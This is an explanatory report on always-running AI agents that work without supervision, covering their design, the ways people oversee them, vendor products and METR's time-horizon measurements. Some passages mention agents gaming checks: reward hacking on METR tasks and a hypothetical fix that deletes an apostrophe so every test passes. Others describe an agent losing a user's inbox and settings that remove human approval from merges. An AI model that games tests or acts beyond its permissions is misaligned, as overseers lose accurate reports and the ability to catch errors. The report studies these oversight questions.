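# Always-running AI agents without supervision: why they are deployed and whether they deliver value

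## What an always-running agent is

An always-running agent is an AI system that starts work when a timer goes off or an event arrives, works with software tools for minutes or hours, saves the results and then shuts down until it is triggered again. No person approves its steps while it works. The industry more often calls it an "always-on agent". Many of these agents write or repair software, and companies also use them to sort mail, moderate content and watch data for anomalies. Their appeal is that work continues while the people who would otherwise do it are busy or asleep.

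### The agent loop

Every agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or send a message by itself. Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies tools, which are commands to read files, search the web, run a program or post to a chat channel.

The harness sends the model a task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the transcript, and sends the longer transcript back to the model, which produces its next request. This cycle, also described in the newsletter emergingai, repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

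That ending is a weak point because it relies on the model to determine when the task is finished. When prompted to check whether they are done, models output "yes" too often, according to software engineer Addy Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026). Many harnesses therefore add a verifier, such as a test suite, a second model or a person, to check whether the output is right.

An ordinary agent keeps no information after a task ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, defines an agent as always-on if what it does now depends on information stored during earlier work, even if it doesn't run every second. A coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks would qualify, though a person might still start every task. That definition is a little too broad for this report, which covers agents that keep stored information and also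 start work without anyone asking.

Always-running agents need not work for long at a stretch. Osmani separates three things that people call "long-running": reasoning through many dependent steps, a process that executes for hours or days, and an agent whose identity and memory outlast any single task. An agent that spends four minutes each morning labelling bug reports is long-running only in the third sense.

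### Five parts around the loop

An always-running agent is idle most of the time. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a cycle in which an event arrives, the agent completes its task and saves information about what happened, and then it goes back to sleep. During sleep, no model is computing and nobody pays for tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure use. Anthropic calls each waking period a run, and the transcript of messages and tool calls a session. *Long-running agents*, documentation from Cloudflare, which hosts such systems, describes agents as "durable identities, not always-on processes".

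Within a run, an always-running agent uses the same loop as any other agent. It differs in the system around that loop, which Anthropic divides into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

**Event inbox.** Events, such as a customer's bug report or an alarm from a monitoring program, all go into an inbox. If their sources called the agent directly, two events arriving together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event. Anthropic's simplest version of the inbox has a database table of events, a handler that adds to the table, and a worker that reads from it and starts runs. The table also records each event's status, and the system can discard duplicates.

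**Timers.** A timer produces events at set times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can schedule hourly, nightly and weekly runs, as well as single runs, such as a clean-up job in two weeks. The shortest interval is one hour. A schedule has to be in durable storage to survive a restart, as it does on Cloudflare's system. A timer held only in a program's memory is lost when the program stops.

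**Memory.** A new session starts blank, so anything the agent needs from earlier runs must be stored outside the model. The simplest setup Osmani describes is a short script with two files, one listing the tasks and one recording progress, which the agent reads at the start of each run. Anthropic's engineers keep the log of every event outside the harness so that if the harness crashes, a new one can fetch the log and continue from the last entry.

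Memory can also preserve old mistakes. Ding and colleagues describe a summary written months ago that overrides fresh evidence, and a stored credential that still gives access to a system long after its owner meant that access to end. Correcting the current instructions fixes neither problem, because the fault is in the stored memory. Ding and colleagues found that researchers have worked more on accumulating and retrieving such information than on governing or undoing it.

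An always-running agent's permissions have to be set before the run starts, because nobody is present to refuse an action. Anthropic's scheduled runs show no approval prompts, so the owner chooses in advance which code, internet addresses and outside services the agent can reach. The defaults are tight for code changes, which the agent can save only to its own separate branches, but loose for outside services, since the agent can use and write to every one the owner has connected. Permissions can also require a person's approval for selected actions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) reported that Claude Duet, an Anthropic work agent that operates while its user's devices are off, needs approval before certain steps. Osmani notes that in the better designs, the run pauses with its state intact and uses no computing power until the answer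 comes.

**Outbox.** The outbox delivers the agent's results to somebody. AWS's *Introducing Pizza Bot, an open source inbox for AI agents* describes an agent that reports back when it finishes or gets stuck, and otherwise stays quiet. Engineers also use "outbox" for a safeguard against doing a job twice. Pan (2026) recommends writing the record of a run and its result to the database in a single operation. When the trigger fires again, the system skips the job if it finds a completed record. Without this safeguard, a repeated trigger could make the agent fix the same bug twice or email the same customer twice.

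### One night's work

Suppose a company sells invoicing software and leaves an agent to maintain the code. At 2:00 a.m. a customer reports that the invoice export crashes. The report arrives in the event inbox, and the worker starts a run. The harness prepares a clean machine, copies the repository (the project's files and their history) onto it, and loads the agent's notes from earlier runs.

The agent first tries to reproduce the bug. The customer's name was O'Brien, so it creates a fictitious customer with an apostrophe in the name, runs the export and gets the same crash. It then writes an automated test, a small program that runs one piece of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The test fails because the bug is still there. The agent changes the export code and runs the new test along with the company's several thousand existing ones. Two of the existing tests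 fail, so it revises the change, and at 2:31 all the tests pass.

Next the agent makes a commit, which is a saved set of changes with a record of who made them and when. The commit goes on a branch, a parallel version of the code separate from the main version. The agent then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the changes to the main version, with a description and a line-by-line comparison of old and new code. Most companies run the automated tests again at this point, on a central server. The agent posts a link to the pull request in the team's chat channel, saves a note about apostrophes and goes idle again at 2:40.

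The customer's export stays broken until the fix is merged and released. Merging applies the branch's changes to the main version of the software. A release makes a new version available to users, and may come minutes or weeks after the merge. An agent that stops at the pull request has only proposed a change, so counts of commits or pull requests are a poor measure of how many improvements reached users.

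The customer is fictitious, but the arrangement is an ordinary product feature in 2026. Anthropic suggests a version in which a monitoring alarm starts the agent, which drafts a pull request for the engineer on duty. Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026) describes a similar feature in Cursor, a code editor, where the agent investigates logs and recent code changes before it proposes a fix. GitHub, which hosts code for much of the software industry, describes a nightly job for its Copilot agent in *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent* (2026). The job looks for failing tests, tries to fix them and opens a draft pull request.

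### Where a person can stand

A person could approve each step of that night's run: the export command, the code edit and the commit. This arrangement, in which work stops until somebody agrees to it, is called a human in the loop. Somebody has to be awake at 2 a.m., or the run waits until morning. Repeated approvals also wear people down. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) describes this approval fatigue as the typical failure, because every request comes to feel the same, no matter what it would permit.

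Someone could instead watch the run and interrupt it if something goes wrong. This is called having a human on the loop, and the work continues unless that person steps in. Anthropic and the payments company Stripe both provide a web page where an engineer can follow a run as it happens. This arrangement also requires someone to be awake, though one person might watch several agents.

The reviewer who reads the pull request at 9 a.m. is also in the loop, but only once, just before the work would take effect. Osmani worries that the reviewer reads the agent's summary instead of the changes. Some rules make this review stricter than a review between colleagues. If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked GitHub's Copilot for a change cannot provide one, so a second person has to review it.

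Finally, people may look only when something fails. Osmani calls this management by exception, and it works only as well as the alarm that reports failures. Anthropic warns users that a green status on a scheduled run means only that the session began and ended without an infrastructure error, so the task itself may have failed. Tests can also miss mistakes. Suppose the agent fixed the crash by deleting the apostrophe in O'Brien. The export would run and every test would pass, but the invoices would go out to OBrien. This is an escaped error, a mistake that passes every check and takes effect. Under management by exception, nobody would look for it because no failure was reported. A reviewer reading the change at nine might have caught it, but the review would have taken part of the morning.

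A product's general description can also leave out steps that require a person. By default, GitHub does not run a repository's own test workflows on Copilot's changes until someone clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. Copilot can run tests on its own temporary machine without this approval. In March 2026, GitHub let administrators remove the approval step, and acknowledged that doing so trades some security for speed (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

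### Three senses of "unattended"

"Unattended" can describe the run, the merge or the whole process from trigger to release, and people can easily switch between these meanings when they make claims about autonomy.

Stripe's *Minions* calls the company's coding agents "fully unattended", which is true of the run itself. The agent works on a machine cut off from the internet and from live payment systems, so Stripe can skip permission checks, and nobody interacts with the agent between the opening message and the finished proposal. But an engineer starts the run, usually by tagging the agent in a chat thread. An engineer also looks at the result and decides whether to open the pull request, which another engineer then reviews. InfoQ (2026) reported in March that the agents were producing more than 1,300 pull requests a week, up from 1,000 in earlier trials, all of them reviewed by people and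 none containing code that a person wrote. Strictly, minions started this way are not always-running agents, since they wait for a person to call them. GitHub describes its nightly repair job in milder terms, but the job involves one person fewer, because a timer starts the run and the first person to see anything is the one who opens the draft.

For some time, vendors promised that a person would still decide whether to merge an agent's work. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* says that Copilot's cloud agent does not merge its own work and that the final decision stays with the user. That assurance now depends on a setting. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, that counts an approval from Copilot's reviewing software towards the number a repository requires. If a repository requires only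 one approval, a change could then meet the requirement without a person having read it.

The whole process would be unattended only if the release were also automatic and software monitored it for problems afterwards. Osmani's highest level of autonomy comes close: a managing agent starts on a trigger, assigns work to other agents, checks their results and retries failures. People still write the policies, and the managing agent refers some cases to them. Osmani also complains that people confuse how far one agent may go alone with how many agents a person can coordinate. A company could run a hundred agents but give them little autonomy because a person reviews every merge.

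Removing a person from the process saves time but also removes a chance to catch a mistake, so the three senses carry different costs. Each run costs money whether or not its output is any good. Osmani warns that an agent without spending limits can use up a week's budget in an afternoon, and Stripe allows at most two rounds of its central tests per run because each round takes tokens, computing and time. Checking the output takes time that people could spend on other work. When an error goes uncaught, someone has to find it, undo it and make amends to the customer. A deployment is worthwhile only if its good output is worth more than the combined cost of running the agent, checking its work and dealing with uncaught errors. Judging that for Stripe would require knowing not just that it has 1,300 pull requests a week, but also how many hours reviewers spend, how much the failed runs cost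 and how many cases like O'Brien's there are.

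## Why agents are being left to run unattended

During 2026, always-running agents went from a hobbyist's experiment to a standard product of the large AI companies. The people who build and use them give several reasons: models can handle longer tasks, each solved task costs less, some work arrives at night, many agents can run at once, and an agent that keeps stopping for approval gets little done. Each reason holds for some work, but most leave out the effort of checking the output.

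### From OpenClaw to Autopilot

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, made unattended agents popular in early 2026. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who said his agent had "done eight hours of work while you slept", including drafting three project plans and booking travel. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe had an agent arrange a dry-cleaning pickup. The agent agreed a time with the cleaner by email, watched the doorbell camera to confirm that the clothes were gone, and reported back. Enthusiasts began holding OpenClaw meetups, which Greenstein thought unusual for such a young tool.

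Other early users found that managing the agents took a lot of work. They spent their time reading logs, reviewing output and stepping in before something went wrong, and one of them, a safety researcher at Meta, lost an entire inbox. Greenstein himself compared the agent to a toddler that somebody has to watch. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much and clean up afterwards, or check everything and wonder why they have more work than before. These are anecdotes, mostly from people who work in AI, and they date from February 2026, before the models behind the later products came out. Diamandis's account is also an anecdote, and he measures the night's work in hours and documents without saying how much of it he used.

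The large companies followed within months. Google introduced Gemini Spark, which takes on longer tasks for its user, to a limited group and widened access in July (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). On 29 September OpenAI launched dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer, can work 24 hours a day and connects to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese version of the launch page (OpenAI, 2026, *dots のご紹介*). By 2 December OpenAI had extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

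Microsoft began releasing its version, Autopilot, to customers in its Frontier programme on 17 November, according to Spataro's *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (2026). Autopilot monitors a worker's mail and chat channels, follows up on commitments and runs recurring jobs such as a daily status email. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article by Theodor Dimache, also lists products from Amazon, Meta and SpaceXAI.

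Most of these products are more supervised than their slogans suggest. In OpenAI's example, a dot notices that a television its user bought has dropped in price, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request only once the user approves. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026), Autopilot fills in an expense report from receipts but checks with the user before submitting it. But administrators can also have Autopilot's actions approved automatically, so the amount of supervision depends on each customer's settings.

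### Longer tasks at lower prices

Anthropic's developer guide credits the return of always-on agents to better models, which more reliably interpret what a user wants and check in when they should. Their time horizon, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long it would take a human, has reached hours and is still growing. Leaving an agent to run overnight is of little use if it can manage only five minutes of work.

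Errors accumulate over a long task, which is the weak point of leaving agents unattended. Shyamal Anadkat, a former engineer at OpenAI, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over 20 steps. If every step has to be right, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. To finish 90% of such tasks, the agent would need about 99.5% accuracy on each step.

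That calculation assumes steps fail independently and that nothing repairs a failure. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and tries again will do better than 36%, so the figure is too pessimistic for code with good tests. The figure is more accurate for a job like sorting mail, where no test detects a message filed in the wrong folder.

Anthropic's other reason is lower cost. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its model Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than the earlier Opus 5. On typical work, the saving was 40%. The cost per solved task can fall because each attempt is cheaper or because fewer attempts fail. Long tasks benefit from both, since a failure near the end wastes everything the agent has already spent.

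These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the larger one comes from a single benchmark. A benchmark also has a built-in verifier that checks which tasks the model solved. A company has to check the results itself, and cheaper models do little to lower the cost of doing so. Suppose a run costs $10 and an engineer's review of the result costs $30. Cutting the price of the run by 78% brings the total from $40 to $32.20, a saving of about 20%. If the company then starts three times as many runs, it will have three times as many results to review.

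### Nights, parallel work and waiting

A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of the hours in a week, so if bug reports and alarms arrived evenly around the clock, about three quarters would come in when the office was closed. Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, described to Goldman a system of agents that investigate security alerts as they arrive. The agents query databases of known threats, filter out false alarms and decide which cases need an analyst. Without the agents, analysts would face thousands of warnings.

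Agents are most useful overnight when their work can take effect before morning, but then nobody is there to catch a mistake. Vootkuri's agents could block legitimate customers or let an intruder into the network, so he gives them narrow limits and many safeguards. Greenstein would let an agent scan messages or follow the news overnight but was not sure he would let it answer customer feedback. The gain is smaller when an agent only prepares drafts, such as the pull request that is ready when a reviewer arrives at 9 a.m.

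A company can also run many agents in parallel, whereas hiring more people is slow and expensive. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) describes infrastructure for developers that keeps agents running for days and a harness that coordinates subagents, which are agents that take on parts of a larger task. The limit is the number of people who can judge the results. If ten agents each open one pull request an hour and a review takes 15 minutes, every hour of agent work creates two and a half hours of review, which is more than one reviewer can keep up with.

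The most direct argument for letting agents run unattended is that they lose time waiting for approval. An agent that repeatedly worked for 10 minutes and then waited 50 minutes for approval would be active a sixth of the time, or 80 minutes in an eight-hour day. Without the approvals, it could do six times as much work. If an agent works for *w* minutes and then waits for *d*, its active share is *w*/(*w* + *d*), so halving the wait to 25 minutes would raise the share from 17% to 29%, which is less than double.

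But an idle agent is much cheaper than an idle employee. In a well-designed system, a paused run uses no computing power, so the main loss is delay. Three approvals at 50 minutes each add two and a half hours to a repair. That would matter to a customer with a broken invoice export, but might go unnoticed by someone expecting a report on Friday. The company could also run six agents at once and get as much work done as one agent that never waits. The person approving their steps would then get a request every 10 minutes on average, often enough to start causing approval fatigue.

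Removing the approvals also leaves up to six times as much finished work to check at the end. The company benefits if one review of a finished result takes less time than the separate approvals did and catches about as many mistakes. Tests can make that true for code, but it is harder to see how it would be true for emails the agent has already sent.

### Who gains from longer runs

Firms that sell model use by the token earn more when agents run longer, whether or not the runs succeed. *‘A new OS for work’* (Constantin, 2026) reported at the time of the announcement that Microsoft charges for Autopilot by usage. The price comparison above and the claim, discussed below, that people give agents too little autonomy both come from Anthropic, which sells model use. Buyers therefore have good reason to want the same measurements from someone else, though Anthropic's commercial interest is not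 evidence that the comparison or the claim is wrong.

The incentive changes under a flat subscription, where every extra hour of agent work costs the seller money. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, why the first release of dots was so limited, and he said that they need a lot of computing power. OpenAI later added dots to the Plus plan at no extra cost, which it credited to improvements in efficiency. It has a reason to keep their running costs down, though it also gains if subscribers come to depend on them. Even sellers that charge by usage have to worry about customers' bills. Microsoft gives administrators a page that tracks Autopilot's spending, and Spataro promotes a feature of Copilot that chooses a model for each task partly by cost.

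### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people supervise agents. It draws on Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access its models. In the API data, the researchers could see each action and its context but could not connect the actions into sessions.

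The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

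Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. In the terms of the previous section, these users moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. Because they were still present, their sessions are weak evidence about agents that run unattended.

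The API sample comes a little closer to always-running agents. Anthropic had Claude score each action for autonomy and risk from 1 to 10, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Routine checks of computer systems' health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Monitoring email and alerting people to urgent messages scored 7.5 and 1.7, while releasing bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and 3.6. In these examples, people gave agents the most freedom when the job was to watch something and report. The scores are rough, since Claude produced them and some of the actions may have been simulations.

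Across the whole sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. The true share with a person involved is probably lower than 73%, because Claude tended to identify human involvement where there was none. However, the figure may also miss customers' later reviews of an agent's output, which Anthropic cannot see.

### Whether agents could be left alone for longer

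Anthropic concludes from three pieces of evidence that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were coming to trust abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. METR, which tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the longest turns lasted about 42 minutes.

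The comparison with METR is the weakest of the three. METR's figure is the time a person would need for a task, whereas Anthropic's is the time the agent took. If Claude works about seven times as fast as a person, it does about five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn, which would account for the gap. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate, in tests where a failure harms nobody. A company that left an agent alone with such tasks would have to find and fix the half that failed. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

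The steady growth of the longest turns has other possible causes, including improvements to the product and more ambitious projects. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter, though the models had not become worse. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more limited tasks at work. If so, the measure depends heavily on who is using the product and for what, so it is a poor guide to how much of the models' ability goes unused.

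The results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence because they include success as well as time. But a better model would raise the success rate and reduce the need to intervene even if people were already giving each model as much freedom as it could handle. To show an overhang, researchers would have to give the same model more freedom on some tasks than on others and compare the results, including the errors that got through, which this study did not do.

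Many of the stops would also remain if agents had more freedom. When Claude Code stopped to ask something, it was offering a choice between approaches 35% of the time, clarifying a vague request 13% of the time, and asking for a password or other access 12% of the time. It was seeking approval or confirmation before acting only 11% of the time. An agent working overnight would have to guess which approach the user preferred and what a vague request meant, or leave those questions until morning.

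Later data give the claim some support. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about five when the user was a novice at the task and 12 when the user was an expert. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the kind of work, its estimated value and the model family. So the same models do more on their own for some people than for others, as one would expect if many users leave some of the models' ability unused.

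However, the experts contributed knowledge of the task. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. When sessions showed clear signs of failure, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in a success verifiable from the transcript, against 4% of the novices'. Nobody corrects an unattended agent during a run, so its owner has to put their knowledge of the task into the instructions and tests beforehand.

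The June report leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which would include scheduled overnight runs. It also counts actions instead of minutes, so it cannot show whether the longest turns recovered after January. Its data end months before OpenAI launched dots and Microsoft released Autopilot. Together, the two studies make it plausible that many people could supervise coding agents less closely, but they provide little evidence of how well agents work when nobody is there.

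### Adoption on GitHub

Outside researchers have measured how widely developers use coding agents, but not how closely they supervise them. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents, such as instruction files written for an agent or commits that name an agent as co-author. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. By the end of May their estimate had risen to between 31.63% and 38.23%.

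Adoption was somewhat more common in younger projects, but large and mature projects adopted agents at about the same rate as small ones. Robbes and colleagues also found that commits made with an agent's help were larger than those people made alone, and that many added features or fixed bugs. The adoption estimates could be too low, because developers can switch off most of the traces agents leave.

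Adoption in this sense covers every degree of supervision, because a developer who approves each action and one who lets an agent answer bug reports overnight can leave the same co-author line in a commit. By May 2026, about a third of these projects had a tool that could work unattended, but the figures don't measure how many projects used it that way.

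## How well agents do alone on long tasks

METR estimates that by November 2026, the best AI models could complete technical tasks that take a skilled person a working week about half the time, up from its earlier estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. That success rate is useful if someone can tell the good results from the bad, but an always-running agent often has nobody there to check.

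### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person took one hour and another took four, the length would be two hours, the square root of 1 × 4. Where METR has no reliable times, it generally uses an expert's estimate.

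An agent then attempts every task several times without help, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or fail. METR's staff review runs that look like reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the intended task, and correct the scores where necessary.

Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, which gives the chance *p* that an agent completes a task:

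*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are two numbers METR estimates for each agent from its passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A larger β means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate, *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than *h*.

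An agent's horizon differs from the time it can keep running, as the comparison with Claude Code's longest turns showed. A long series of small jobs doesn't count as a long task either. METR would treat 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same reasoning, an agent that labels bug reports every morning for a year has to be right every morning but needs a horizon of only a few minutes.

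The people METR hires to time its tasks have never seen the project, like new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. A company that reads METR's time horizon as hours of its own engineers' work will therefore overestimate how much of that work an agent can replace.

### The November 2026 update

By the spring of 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended.

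Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits both figures to the news site The Information. At that rate, the length grows about tenfold in a year. Going from five hours to 40 takes three doublings, or 11 months, which is close to the time between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. However, most of the human times in the new set of test tasks are estimates, because few people have been timed on a task that takes a week or more.

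The models did worse when the work required judgment and no program could score the answer. METR had them design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of the designs good enough to use. Still, METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, an improvement on a year earlier, when it rated every model clearly below. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

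The likely reason is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, needs a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that success is easy to recognise in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but hard to recognise when it is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. However, METR has only a few tasks that test judgment, and its own staff were the judges in one of them, so the results show a weakness but not how large it is.

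OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, gives evidence from everyday work. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Completing about half of the two-to-four-hour tasks would put the agents' 50% horizon on this work at around three hours, less than a tenth of a working week.

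Checking on a training run involves watching and reporting, the kind of work in which people already gave agents the most freedom in Anthropic's data. Complex inference code is closer to what a company would hope to have finished overnight. The experiments are also expensive. Udinmwen put the computing bills of the heaviest users among AI researchers at up to $23,000 a day.

The gap looks wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an investor, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times higher. However, METR did not measure those longer horizons. Others had extrapolated them from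 the models' scores on a separate index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap agrees with OpenAI's own finding that its models do less well on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

### What a 50% horizon leaves out

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a company gives it ten week-long tasks. About five results will be right. An engineer who reviews all ten can keep the correct ones and send the rest back. If nobody reviews them, the company releases about five failures along with the successes and doesn't know which are which.

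Unattended work needs a much higher success rate, and the corresponding tasks are much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. A β of 0.6 roughly reproduces both figures. With that value, METR's formula gives the following horizons:

| Success rate | Length of the task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 71 minutes |
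| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolated. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The formula is also unreliable for such short tasks, because Opus 4.6 sometimes failed ones that should have been very easy, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR recalculated the curve as if the model had passed everything under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. That steeper curve would put the 99% horizon at four or five minutes instead of 20 seconds. On either curve, the model is dependable only on tasks that take a person a few minutes or less, even though it can do tasks many hours long half the time.

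An agent that runs every night and succeeds 80% of the time still fails 73 times a year. At 99%, it fails three or four times. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a failure. Missing news summaries do little harm, but the same number of wrong invoices could be expensive.

METR's scores also overstate how well agents would do in most workplaces. Its tasks have clear instructions and do not involve other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Maintainers of software projects, for instance, reject some code that passes every test.

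### How firm the estimates are

Estimates of any one model's horizon are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR had few very long tasks, and the model passed too many of the others for them to show where its limit was. The estimates also depend heavily on which tasks are included. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cut the model's 50% horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

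The human times add more uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks in the January set and used an expert's estimate instead. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than they seem, which would make the best models' horizons too long. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found an error in the other direction. METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length, and accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

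Nguyen and Fithian also question whether tasks that take humans longer are always harder for machines. They analysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than a model that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. This mostly affects older models, because the best ones passed 30 minutes long ago. But it also makes task length a poor guide for choosing small jobs for an agent, since a 20-minute job may be no harder for it than a five-minute one.

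METR derives the 80% horizon, which matters more for unattended work, from a curve with only two adjustable numbers rather than measuring it separately. METR (2026) acknowledged that a model can get better at long, difficult tasks and end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the improvement flattens its curve. Other reasonable curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The growth rate is more robust. ErnestScribbler tried several ways of treating the human task times, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%, though individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. If every task were really half as long as METR thinks, all the horizons would halve but would still double at the same pace. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four statistical models that fit METR's past results about equally well but give very different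 forecasts. There is good evidence that agents are improving quickly, but a manager can't use a published horizon to decide which jobs are safe to leave to an agent overnight.

### Slips, repairs and repeated attempts

Mistakes accumulate over a long run. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of finishing 100 independent steps without a mistake, roughly the same as in the earlier example of 20 steps at 95% accuracy.

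Now suppose the agent notices and repairs 80% of its mistakes. The chance that a step leaves a lasting mistake falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a correct result rises to 0.998 to the 100th power, about 82%. To reach 95%, the agent would have to repair about 95% of its mistakes. It can only repair the ones it notices. A program crash reveals a mistake at once, but a misread instruction may affect everything that follows without producing an error.

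An owner can also run the whole task several times. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of producing at least one correct result. That is a large gain if the owner can recognise a correct result. An owner who has to pick one at random still has a 30% chance of getting a correct result, despite paying for five runs.

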